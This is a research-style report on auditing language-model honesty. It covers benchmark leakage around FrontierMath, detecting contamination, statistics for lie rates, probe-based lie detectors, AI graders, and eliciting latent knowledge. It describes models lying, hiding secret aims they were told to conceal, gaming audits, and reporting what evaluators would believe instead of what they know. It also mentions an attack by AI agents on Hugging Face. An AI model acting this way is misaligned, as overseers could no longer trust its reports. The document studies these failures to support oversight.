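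OpenAI's employees publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". One of them, Nat McAleese, said that the company had not used its data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score. But he said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

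The critics' main worry applied even if nobody lied. Several commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to decide which experiments to pursue. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on data without noticing. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to the holdout set itself. He wanted to see how the model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI would receive the wording of all 50. A developer with only the wording could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems.

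Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It has since published what OpenAI can see. When it tested GPT-5.4, the position was:

| | Problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Romer's objection therefore doesn't apply to the 20 hidden problems in Tier 4, but it does apply to the 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions are hidden. OpenAI kept its exclusive access to part of the benchmark after the corrections of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

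Epoch AI can now compare scores on the problems OpenAI has and the ones it doesn't. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the hidden ones. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, describes this as no evidence of over-fitting. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%, respectively. A model that had trained on the solutions should score higher on the problems OpenAI had than on the hidden ones.

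The comparison is weaker than it looks because the hidden problems may be easier. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro could have solved only 10% of the visible problems without help. A leak that raised this to 25% would produce the scores Epoch AI reported. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI says this difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 problems in the smaller group, the true advantage could be as large as about 25 points. Choosing at random which questions to hide would make the two groups equally hard on average, but the smaller group would still have few problems.

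### Detecting contamination from outside

An auditor who can't inspect the training data can look for signs of memorisation in what the model writes. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a test of this kind. If a text is new to a model, showing it similar texts first usually helps it predict what comes next. If the model has memorised the text, the additions help less and can disturb its recall. The test has four steps:

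1. Take a document from the suspect set, give the model the text up to some point, and see whether it produces the correct next word-piece.
2. Ask again, with excerpts from three similar documents in the set placed in front.
3. Repeat this at up to 16 points in the document. Most points show no change, so the researchers choose those where the last few words also appear in the added excerpts.
4. Among the points where the excerpts changed the result, calculate how often they turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

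In one example, the excerpts changed a small model's predictions at 13 points in a patent from its training data, and 11 of those predictions got worse. In a patent from 2025, which the model could not have seen, the excerpts changed 11 predictions, and only one got worse.

Lau and colleagues tried the test on 11 models with published training data. It detected 116 of the 129 cases in which a model had trained on a collection of documents (90%), and wrongly flagged 9 of the 179 in which it hadn't (5%). Some of this success could reflect differences between old and new texts, since a program that read the texts without consulting any model could partly tell the two groups apart. In a fairer trial, the researchers trained models on randomly chosen collections, and the test detected 68% of these collections with false alarms limited to 5%.

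These rates apply to whole collections. When applied to single documents, the test detects only 17.3% of those a model has seen, again with a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose 100 of an auditor's 1,000 questions have leaked. The test would flag about 17 of the leaked questions and 45 of the clean ones. If the auditor removed all 62, the leaked share would fall only from 10% to 8.8%.

The test doesn't yet work well on leading models. It requires the model to continue a text as if it had written the beginning itself, and some companies no longer allow this. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so Lau and colleagues don't treat those results as evidence. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the test didn't clearly separate older texts from ones published in 2026. A very capable model also predicts ordinary text so well that the excerpts make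 little difference. Lau and colleagues accept that a test like this can't prove that a developer trained on particular data.

Access to a model's internal probabilities is only a limited help in detecting leaks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods that use them and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases. In one experiment, 16 cases involved text the model had trained on and 16 involved closely matched text it hadn't. CoDeC, a method that compares predictions with and without similar texts, flagged all 32, so it would be a poor way to find out whether a private split had leaked along with a public one.

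Another method compares the suspect texts with similar ones that were definitely not in the model's training data, and was right in 28 of the 32 cases. But if the two sets differ in some other way, the method can wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the suspect texts. An auditor could avoid this by writing all the questions first and choosing at random which to release. However, Zarzecki and colleagues used at least 1,000 texts for the final comparison, more than most sets of expert questions contain. They conclude that openness about training data is still the most reliable evidence.

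### What a leak does to the lie rate

A leaked answer makes a model look more capable than it is. Its effect on an honesty score is less obvious, because a model that remembers an answer can still lie about it. But the leak turns a hard question into simple recall, and a model's truthfully repeating an answer it has read is weak evidence that it will report a conclusion only it has reached. The model may also lie less about published answers, because they appear plainly in its training text or because users can look them up.

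Suppose an audit has 1,000 questions, and the answers to 200 of them have leaked. The model knows all 200 leaked answers and can work out 200 of the other 800. It lies on 2% of the questions with leaked answers and 12% of the others it can answer.

| | Questions | Answers the model knows | Lies | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 200 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Clean | 800 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 28 | 7% |

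The leak raises the share of answers the model knows from 25% to 40%, and lowers its apparent lie rate from 12% to 7%. If *c* is the leaked fraction of the questions on which the model has a belief,

**observed lie rate = (1 − c) × clean rate + c × leaked rate**

so the audit understates the clean rate by

**c × (clean rate − leaked rate)**

In the example, only 20% of the questions leaked, but c is 50% because the model can answer all of those and only a quarter of the rest. Leaks therefore distort the lie rate most on very hard question sets, where the model can answer few of the questions that didn't leak.

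An auditor who knows c can work backwards:

**clean rate = (observed rate − c × leaked rate) ÷ (1 − c)**

If half the questions have leaked (c = 50%) and the observed lie rate is 7%, the clean rate, meaning the lie rate on questions that haven't leaked, is 14% if the model never lies on leaked questions and 7% if it lies equally often on both kinds. The clean rate should fall between these limits unless the model lies more on leaked questions. The auditor rarely knows c, and the tests for single documents are too weak to estimate it. It is safer to write some new questions after the developer finishes training the model and calculate a separate lie rate for those.

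A leak can change which model a developer chooses as the reference. A candidate whose measured lying rate is 7% because of a leak would be chosen over one with a true rate of 9%, even though the first candidate lies on 12% of the questions that matter.

Wrong answers in the key make leaks harder to interpret. A model may have learned the official answer to a question but be able to work out that this answer is wrong. If it gives the official answer anyway, it is lying, but the auditor marks it as correct. It may do this both with and without pressure, in which case comparing the two replies wouldn't expose the lie. If 5% of the answers in a 1,000-question key are wrong and a fifth of those have leaked, this could happen on 10 questions, or 1% of the set.

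An auditor who corrects errors in an answer key can keep the old answers and use them to detect a leak. A model that gives the same wrong seven-digit number has probably seen the old key, unless it made the same mistake as the question's author. It may also sincerely believe the number, having learned it in training. To check, the auditor can ask the model to solve the problem step by step in a new conversation, without mentioning the test. If its working leads to a different answer, that is evidence that it didn't believe the one in the old key.

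Training on the audit's format is harder to detect, because it can happen even if every question and answer stays secret. A model that has practised on thousands of similar questions may learn to be honest when a prompt looks like one of them, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. A private split won't reveal this if its questions have the same form as the public ones. The close match between most models' full and private MASK scores therefore doesn't show that honesty learned on MASK's prompts carries over to other tasks.

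An auditor can test whether a model lies more outside the audit's format by putting the same facts into different kinds of work, such as a summary for a client or a comment in a spreadsheet. If the model lies on 3% of questions in the audit's format and 15% elsewhere, the 15% better predicts how it would behave as a reference model, because later training uses prompts from ordinary work.

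## How many questions an audit needs and what they cost

The number of questions an audit needs depends on how low a lie rate the auditor has to demonstrate. For a reference model, the required rate depends on how much later training could raise the lie rate while the KL penalty keeps the new model close to the reference model.

### How far training can raise the lie rate

Let *e* be the reference model's lie rate and *p* the lie rate of the trained policy. If the policy's average KL divergence from the reference on the same questions is *K*, then

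**p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≤ K**

The left side is also a KL divergence, but it compares the two models only on whether each answer was a lie. Discarding the rest of the answer can hide differences between the models but can't create them, so this divergence is never larger than the one between their full answers. *K* is measured in *nats* because the logarithms are natural.

The table gives the highest lie rate that the inequality permits:

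| Divergence per answer | Reference lies on 1% | Reference lies on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 3.7% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 22% |

At a divergence of 1 nat per answer, using a reference model that lies a tenth as often lowers the ceiling only from 36% to 22%. To lower it to 5%, the reference model could lie no more than about once in 25 billion answers, a rate too low for any audit to confirm. Divergence adds up over an answer, so an answer of 500 word-pieces reaches 1 nat at only 0.002 nats per word-piece.

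These ceilings are worst cases. A policy reaches them only if all the divergence from training comes from making lies more common, but in practice much of it comes from changes in tone, length and layout. If a lie gets one extra point of reward and β is 1, a lie rate of 1% rises to 2.7%. Raising it to 36% would take about four extra points.

An average over all training prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If overseers can't check 10% of the prompts, an average divergence of 0.1 nats could mean a divergence as high as 1 nat on those prompts. The developer should therefore measure *K* on questions like those in the audit. Even then, a good result for the reference doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is honest, so the auditor has to test that policy as well.

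### Showing that a lie rate is low

A model that lies on 1% of questions has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a lie (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if an auditor finds no lies in 300 answers, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For *n* questions without a lie,

**upper limit on the lie rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 usable questions, meaning questions on which the model has a belief. If the model has a belief on 40% of the questions, the auditor needs 750 to get 300 usable ones, and should write some spares in case the share turns out lower.

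An audit that allows no lies will fail many good models. A model that lies on 0.5% of questions meets the 1% standard, but has only a 22% chance of telling no lies in 300 questions. The auditor can allow a few lies by asking more questions. With n usable questions, the upper limit on the lying rate is about 4.7 ÷ n after one lie and 6.3 ÷ n after two. Two lies in 630 usable questions therefore still support a limit of 1%, and the same model would pass that test 39% of the time.

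All of this assumes the questions are independent. An auditor who asks about 60 facts in five wordings each gets 300 answers, but if the model tends to lie about a fact in every wording or in none, those answers give little more information than 60 would.

### Telling two candidates apart

Choosing between two candidate references takes many more questions than showing that one of them is good enough. If their lie rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of usable questions for each is roughly

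**n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 usable questions per candidate. If each model has a belief on 40% of the questions, the audit needs about 5,800 in all. Distinguishing 2% from 10% takes about 140 usable questions per candidate.

Giving both candidates the same questions can reduce the number needed. If the more honest model lies only where the other one does too, about 780 usable questions are enough to tell a 1% lying rate from a 2% one, because the auditor can ignore every question on which the two behave alike. If the models lie independently of each other, sharing the set barely reduces the number of questions needed, but it still saves the cost of writing a second set.

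### Using the same set again

A developer may have twenty candidates and only one audit set. Say that all twenty lie on 3% of questions and the set has 300 usable ones. Each candidate will tell nine lies on average, but the luckiest will tell only about four. The developer picks that one and reports a lie rate of 1.3%, less than half the true figure. (Versions of one model probably share many of their lies, which would make the effect smaller.)

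The no-lies test has the same weakness. If twenty candidates each lie on 1% of questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one answers 300 without lying. An auditor who knows beforehand that there will be twenty candidates can compensate with about 600 usable questions instead of 300.

That correction fails when the developer changes the candidates in response to the results. A developer who learns which questions a model lied on can train it to answer those honestly and then come back with a better score. There are a few ways to limit this:

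- **A fresh final set.** The developer picks a candidate using one set, and the auditor tests the winner once on another. In the example, the winner would again tell about nine lies.
- **Limited queries.** The auditor fixes the number of attempts and reports only a pass or a fail, without saying which questions went wrong.
- **Retired items.** Once the auditor has disclosed the result on a question, or sent the question to the developer's servers, it moves to a practice set.

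Using a fresh set of questions for every final test multiplies the writing costs. Each reference model needs at least two sets, because the trained policy must be audited too.

### What the questions cost

Paying writers and referees costs far more than running the models. Abouzaid and colleagues list the computing costs of First Proof's second batch as $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for UCLA Moonshot. By October, according to First Proof, the ten problems cost $36 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

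The organisers gave the second batch's thirty referees "modest research funding" but did not publish the amount. The referees met for two days. If each worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours on thirty-nine solutions, or about twelve hours per solution. At an assumed $100 an hour, checking a solution that ChatGPT produced for $12 would cost about $1,200.

The estimates in the table all use the same hourly rate. For GPQA, they include half an hour for each of the three outsiders, plus an assumed hour for the writer and an assumed half-hour for each of the two experts. For FrontierMath, they assume one reviewer needs five hours to solve a problem independently.

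| Item | Cost | Published or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, one question | $350 | Estimated |
| Humanity's Last Exam, prizes for question writers | $500,000, or $200 per question in the final set | Total published; average calculated |
| FrontierMath, one independent check of a problem | $500 | Estimated |
| FrontierMath Erdős, computing for one system | Up to $20,400 | $300 per problem published; total calculated for 68 problems |
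| First Proof second batch, computing | $117 to $4,799 per system | Published |
| First Proof second batch, refereeing | $48,000 | Estimated from published numbers of referees and days |
| First Proof third batch, computing | $36 to about $2,000 for the three systems with published totals | Published |
| Metaculus spring 2026 tournament | A wait of about four months for 297 questions | Published |

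Epoch AI budgets $300 per problem for each system by default. At $350 a question, a GPQA-style audit with 750 questions would cost about $260,000. Stricter selection raises the cost per question. GPQA's Diamond subset keeps 198 of the 448 questions, so each remaining question effectively costs about $800.

The table leaves out the work of finding the answers. The mathematicians behind the second batch needed several days for one problem, four to five weeks for another, and four to five months for a third. An auditor doesn't usually pay for this work, because the mathematicians would have done the research anyway. Gilbert recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that contributors to the second batch debated whether they should be paid, since mathematicians normally pose problems for free but the data are now very valuable to AI companies.

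Questions can also lose their value before anyone uses them. Contributors prepared about twenty for the second batch. Preliminary tests eliminated two, and Gilbert's own problem went into a public set after a run of OpenAI results in the same field suggested that models would soon solve it.

First Proof ran its first batch of problems without funding or formal grading, and some of the solutions proved nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. With proper refereeing, the whole process takes months. The schedule in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) runs from August, when mathematicians began submitting problems, to the publication of results in mid-October.

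Collecting 300 problems at ten a batch and three batches a year would take ten years, even if the model had a belief about every problem. Long proofs are therefore unsuitable for showing that a lie rate is below 1%. An auditor can use short questions for that and keep a few proofs for studying how a model behaves when an argument has a gap.

Waiting for forecasts to resolve costs little money, but the developer may have replaced the candidate model by then. The auditor may therefore have to rely on the first-day comparison between audiences.

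### Access to the model as a substitute for data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity each probe was given, how many queries it was trained on, and how large it was.

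One task was to detect lies by four openly available language models. The models judged whether simple statements were true, and were sometimes instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Each model was tested on about 450 statements, with several transcripts per statement, and no statement was used for both training and testing the probe. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instruction.

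On average, the probes reached these AUROC scores:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using 100 labelled transcripts with access to that one hidden layer worked slightly better than using 3,000 without it. This could save an auditor a lot of money where every label needs an expert. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. On Mistral 24B, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for the missing access.

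The savings largely disappeared when the probes were tested on other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models chose a wrong answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose, without being told to deceive. The probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more than about 560 transcripts tended to make the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie.

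So an auditor can't replace expensive held-back questions with a probe trained on lies that models were instructed to tell. A candidate reference that lies for its own reasons, or out of a habit from training, may leave none of the traces such a probe detects. The study's contour charts also make the results look somewhat better than they are, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which is the same selection effect as picking the luckiest of twenty candidates.

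If a model lies on 1% of questions, even a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers would be unreliable, because only about one in six of the answers it flagged would be lies.

Another of the tasks tested whether an auditor could detect substituted replies. A simulated developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. When the probe saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction, it could not detect the switch, however much data it had. Access to the model's internals helped. These were tiny models with five inputs, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models, but an auditor would face the same problem if a developer sent answers from a more honest model.

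Auditors often get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and more data would not have solved that problem.

### Letting AI models grade first

Experts' time is the main expense, so an auditor could have AI models read the answers first and send only the doubtful ones to people. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested AI graders on a number theory contest that drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code.

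They compared how three models graded directly and with a pipeline. In the pipeline, programs first run the submitted code and record whether it works. The model then summarises the written proof and the code separately, so that neither affects its assessment of the other. It checks the summaries for conflicts before giving a verdict of correct, partial or seriously flawed.

| | Proofs, direct | Proofs, pipeline | Code, direct | Code, pipeline |
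|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| AI grader stricter than human | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Faulty work passed as correct, share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

On code, direct grading matched the humans' verdicts no more often than always giving the most common verdict would have. The pipeline made a clear difference on code, but on proofs it made the graders stricter without making them more accurate overall.

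For an honesty audit, passing faulty work is the worse mistake, because an expert will never see the answer. Humans judged at least 60% of the proofs to be less than "correct", so the graders using the pipeline passed at most about 8% of the faulty ones. But the humans had read AI-written summaries and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to reach their verdicts, so they may have missed some of the same errors as the graders.

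Referees working without such help provide a harder test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the referees' reports from First Proof's second batch. In its method, a model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and each module is then checked separately. The method was tested on sixteen proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. One run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof at once. With both methods, about a quarter of the objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. Further runs of the modular method raised its share of errors found only to 71%.

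The researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which probably made the errors easier to find. A smaller model using the same method on 100 published papers whose authors had later admitted a mistake missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. AI graders can therefore point an expert to a likely error, but an auditor can't treat their failure to find one as proof that an answer is sound.

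Taking a vote among graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, has GPT-5.5 judge each proof three times and accepts it if at least two votes are in favor, with experts checking selected cases. If each vote passes 10% of faulty proofs and the mistakes are independent, the majority passes about 3%. If all three votes make the same mistakes, the majority still passes 10%.

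An audit's results also depend on its grading rules. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has two sets of rules for separating minor errors from substantial ones. Under its olympiad rules, a missing argument is substantial if the proof needs it and it isn't routine. Under its rules for research proofs, the same gap can be minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it that nobody has shown to fail. Graders using the research rules would often excuse a model for calling a hard step "standard", so an honesty auditor should use the stricter rules or have graders record every gap the model didn't admit.

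Some cheaper checks do less than a referee would. Jiang and colleagues had a second language model compare their system's results on the third batch with the published answers, which they note is not a review of the proofs. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that translates results from statistics papers into Lean. The system checked a short test paper for $5.52 and found the planted error, but that paper had only three results, and real research would cost more to check.

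### Checking a random sample

The auditor can also save money by putting many questions to the model and having experts answer only a random sample of them. The 3 ÷ n rule depends on the number of answers checked, so 300 usable answers drawn at random from 10,000 support the same limit as a set of exactly 300. Taking the questions from real work also helps with coverage. The experts can answer the sampled questions after the model has replied, provided they haven't seen its replies.

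Auditors can combine random checks with AI screening. Suppose an AI grader flags 200 of 3,000 usable answers. Experts examine all 200, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 2,800. They find 20 lies among the flagged answers and none in the random sample. The lie rate among the unflagged answers could still be as high as 1%, or 28 lies, so the upper limit for the whole set is 48 in 3,000, or 1.6%. An auditor who checked only the flagged answers would have reported 0.7% and could not have estimated how many lies the grader missed.

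The experts in this example check 500 answers instead of 3,000. If they had drawn all 500 at random, without screening, they would have expected to find about three lies, and the upper limit would also have been about 1.6%. So the screening hardly improves the estimate, but it gives the auditor 20 lies to study instead of three, which makes it much easier to see what the lies have in common.

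## Do honest answers on checkable questions show honesty on the rest?

A random sample of real work can show how often a model lies on questions experts can answer. A developer choosing a reference model also needs the model to be honest on questions no expert can answer. The table shows which kinds of ground truth can exist for four things overseers most need to know.

| What the overseer asks | Expert-only answer | Unreleased answer | Delayed answer |
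|---|---|---|---|
| Is this research result sound? | Often, if specialists can follow the work | Yes, if someone has found an error and not published it | Sometimes, when another laboratory repeats the work |
| Does this code hide a flaw? | Yes, if a specialist can find it | Yes, if someone planted the flaw or hasn't disclosed it | Only if the flaw comes to light (a quiet year doesn't prove the code safe) |
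| What would this plan cause in ten years? | No, specialists can only forecast | No | Yes, after ten years, if someone carries out the plan |
| What is the model trying to achieve? | No | Only for a model that someone trained to have a known goal | Partly, if the model's later behaviour reveals it |

An audit can cover research results and code fairly well, long-term plans only after a long wait, and the model's goals hardly at all. To trust the model on everything in the table, the developer has to argue roughly as follows:

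1. The model was honest on the audit set.
2. The audit set resembles the questions that nobody can check (the *resemblance* premise).
3. The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone can check its answer (the *constancy* premise).
4. So the model is honest on the questions that nobody can check.

People judge each other's honesty from the claims they can check. An employer who checks some of a bookkeeper's accounts and finds them correct will usually trust the rest, unless the rest are of a different kind or the bookkeeper knows which ones the employer checks.

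### Was the model honest on the audit set?

An audit that finds no lies can only set an upper limit on the lie rate, and it can miss a model that conceals the same fact with and without pressure. It can also be hard to decide which answers are lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, using belief elicitation to identify the lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

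Many of the doubtful labels came from tests of whether a model defers to the user. A hint from the user sometimes changed a model's answer at random, either towards or away from the user's opinion, but the original labels counted every change towards it as a lie. An auditor can correct for this by also counting the changes away from the user's opinion. GPT-5's labels matched a human's on 8 of 10 factual cases, so they aren't certain either.

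### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would conclude

The audit questions differ by definition from the others in at least one way, because someone can check the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain why this may matter.

An AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft.

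The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

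The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer in every training case, so the training data don't favour either. If people label some cases wrongly, the data favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. When a thief fools the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

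The same ambiguity affects an audit. Suppose a model knows the true answer to every question. What it reports could follow any of these rules:

| What the model reports | Overseers can check | Only experts can check | Nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own belief | True | True | True |
| What an overseer would conclude | True | False where overseers would be wrong | False where overseers would be wrong |
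| What the best expert would conclude | True | True | False where experts would be wrong |

Questions whose answers only experts know expose a model that gives the answer an overseer would reach. This is useful because training on overseers' approval rewards that behaviour. But a model that gives the answer the best expert would reach passes the same audit as an honest model.

Christiano and colleagues reach this point by having a person operate the vault and try to fool others. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened, so her labels penalise a reporter that gives the observer's answers. But a reporter could learn to check for all hundred weaknesses, as an ideally thorough person would. It would match every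 label and still miss an attack that exploits a property of transistors no human knows about.

The operator could learn more physics with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network may learn things in training much more efficiently than any process of explanation could teach them to people. A model that predicts how proteins fold might take far less work to build than one that can explain why they fold that way. The operator would then be unable to learn some of what the predictor had learned.

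Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and reject a training method if they can describe any plausible way for it to fail. This isn't evidence that models usually become human simulators, and they find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn.

Using questions whose answers only become known later narrows the gap further, since a model that repeats expert opinion will be wrong whenever events surprise the experts. But someone has to record the event before the answer can be checked. "Will inspectors report a crack in this bridge by June?" is a different question from "Is there a crack?", and a model could answer the first perfectly without ever mentioning a crack that inspectors would miss.

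This is a particular worry when the reference is a pretrained model. Where all the experts are wrong, the model's most likely answer is probably the same wrong answer, and later training would tend to preserve it.

### A proof that behaviour can't settle it

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable given what it has observed. In their setup, some facts are hidden from the evaluator, which rewards answers that match its own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is a model that reports the evaluator's best guess.

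They prove two results about models capable enough to earn the highest possible reward under any change in conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every such model is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided training doesn't favor some equally capable models over others.

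One example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. The model could learn to report whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct, and either would match every label. The two answers differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but only experiments can show how often training goes wrong. Real training may well produce one kind of model more often, for instance because reporting a belief is simpler than simulating a person. The proof also covers only methods that depend on a model's behaviour, so evidence from inside the model might still help.

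### Christiano's experiments and what came after

Paul Christiano had proposed such experiments earlier in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He imagines a language model that has read plenty of English and French but few translations. Researchers train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and definitions, where they can check the answers. They then ask it about tone, which they pretend they can't check. The model must understand tone to some extent, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone to see whether it reports what it knows.

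Christiano expected this simple version to fail. He suggested also training the model to give plausible answers about tone, since people can recognise a plausible answer without knowing the right one. The model would then have to either tell the truth about tone or bluff convincingly. Because it already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth everywhere might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

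He proposed using only three to five categories because the real problem offers few examples to learn from. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought, and some only after very thorough analysis. The next step up is questions that people never get right. His main concern was that the model could imitate the many honest answers about French on the internet. He suggested that games such as StarCraft would be a better test if the model had read nothing about them.

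Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) later tested part of this idea in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. By default, the reward models favoured answers in the style of characters found in internet text, instead of learning to judge whether answers followed the instructions.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had more success by reading a model's activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A probe trained on easier questions recovered 75% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts on harder ones. This suggests that a model's knowledge can still be read from its activations when questions get harder, at least when researchers have trained it to make errors.

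Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained one probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to maths problems. They also tested methods that use no labels. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points.

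In the most encouraging result, a model trained to admit its wrong answers also admitted to secret aims. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told them to keep the aim confidential. The original model always denied having a secret aim, while the trained one nearly always admitted it (an F1 score of 0.98) and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

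Here honesty transferred from questions anyone can check to one that overseers normally can't. But the aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it had read. A goal acquired in training may be harder for a model to describe. The trained model was more honest under questioning, but it still pursued its secret aims as successfully as before, so it was no safer to leave unsupervised.

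Wang and colleagues tested honesty training on several kinds of lie, including one model's denials of a goal it had acquired in training. Training only on data unrelated to the tests raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%. So honesty carries over to some extent, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest even with the prompt.

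*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer. This could help overseers, but if a reference model lies and then confesses, its answers are still a poor reference.

None of these studies is quite the experiment Christiano described, which requires truthful answers in some categories and merely plausible ones in another. An auditor can run a simple version on a candidate reference model by leaving out each subject in turn, predicting its lie rate from the others, and seeing how far off the prediction is. Suppose the model lies on 1% of questions in mathematics, 1% in chemistry, 2% in law and 8% in software. An auditor who couldn't check software and used the average of the other three would predict a lie rate of 1.3%, about a sixth of the real figure.

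Sorting the questions by how hard they are to check is also useful. If a model lies twice as often on questions that take an expert a day to check as on those that take an overseer a minute, it could easily lie even more often on questions no one can check.

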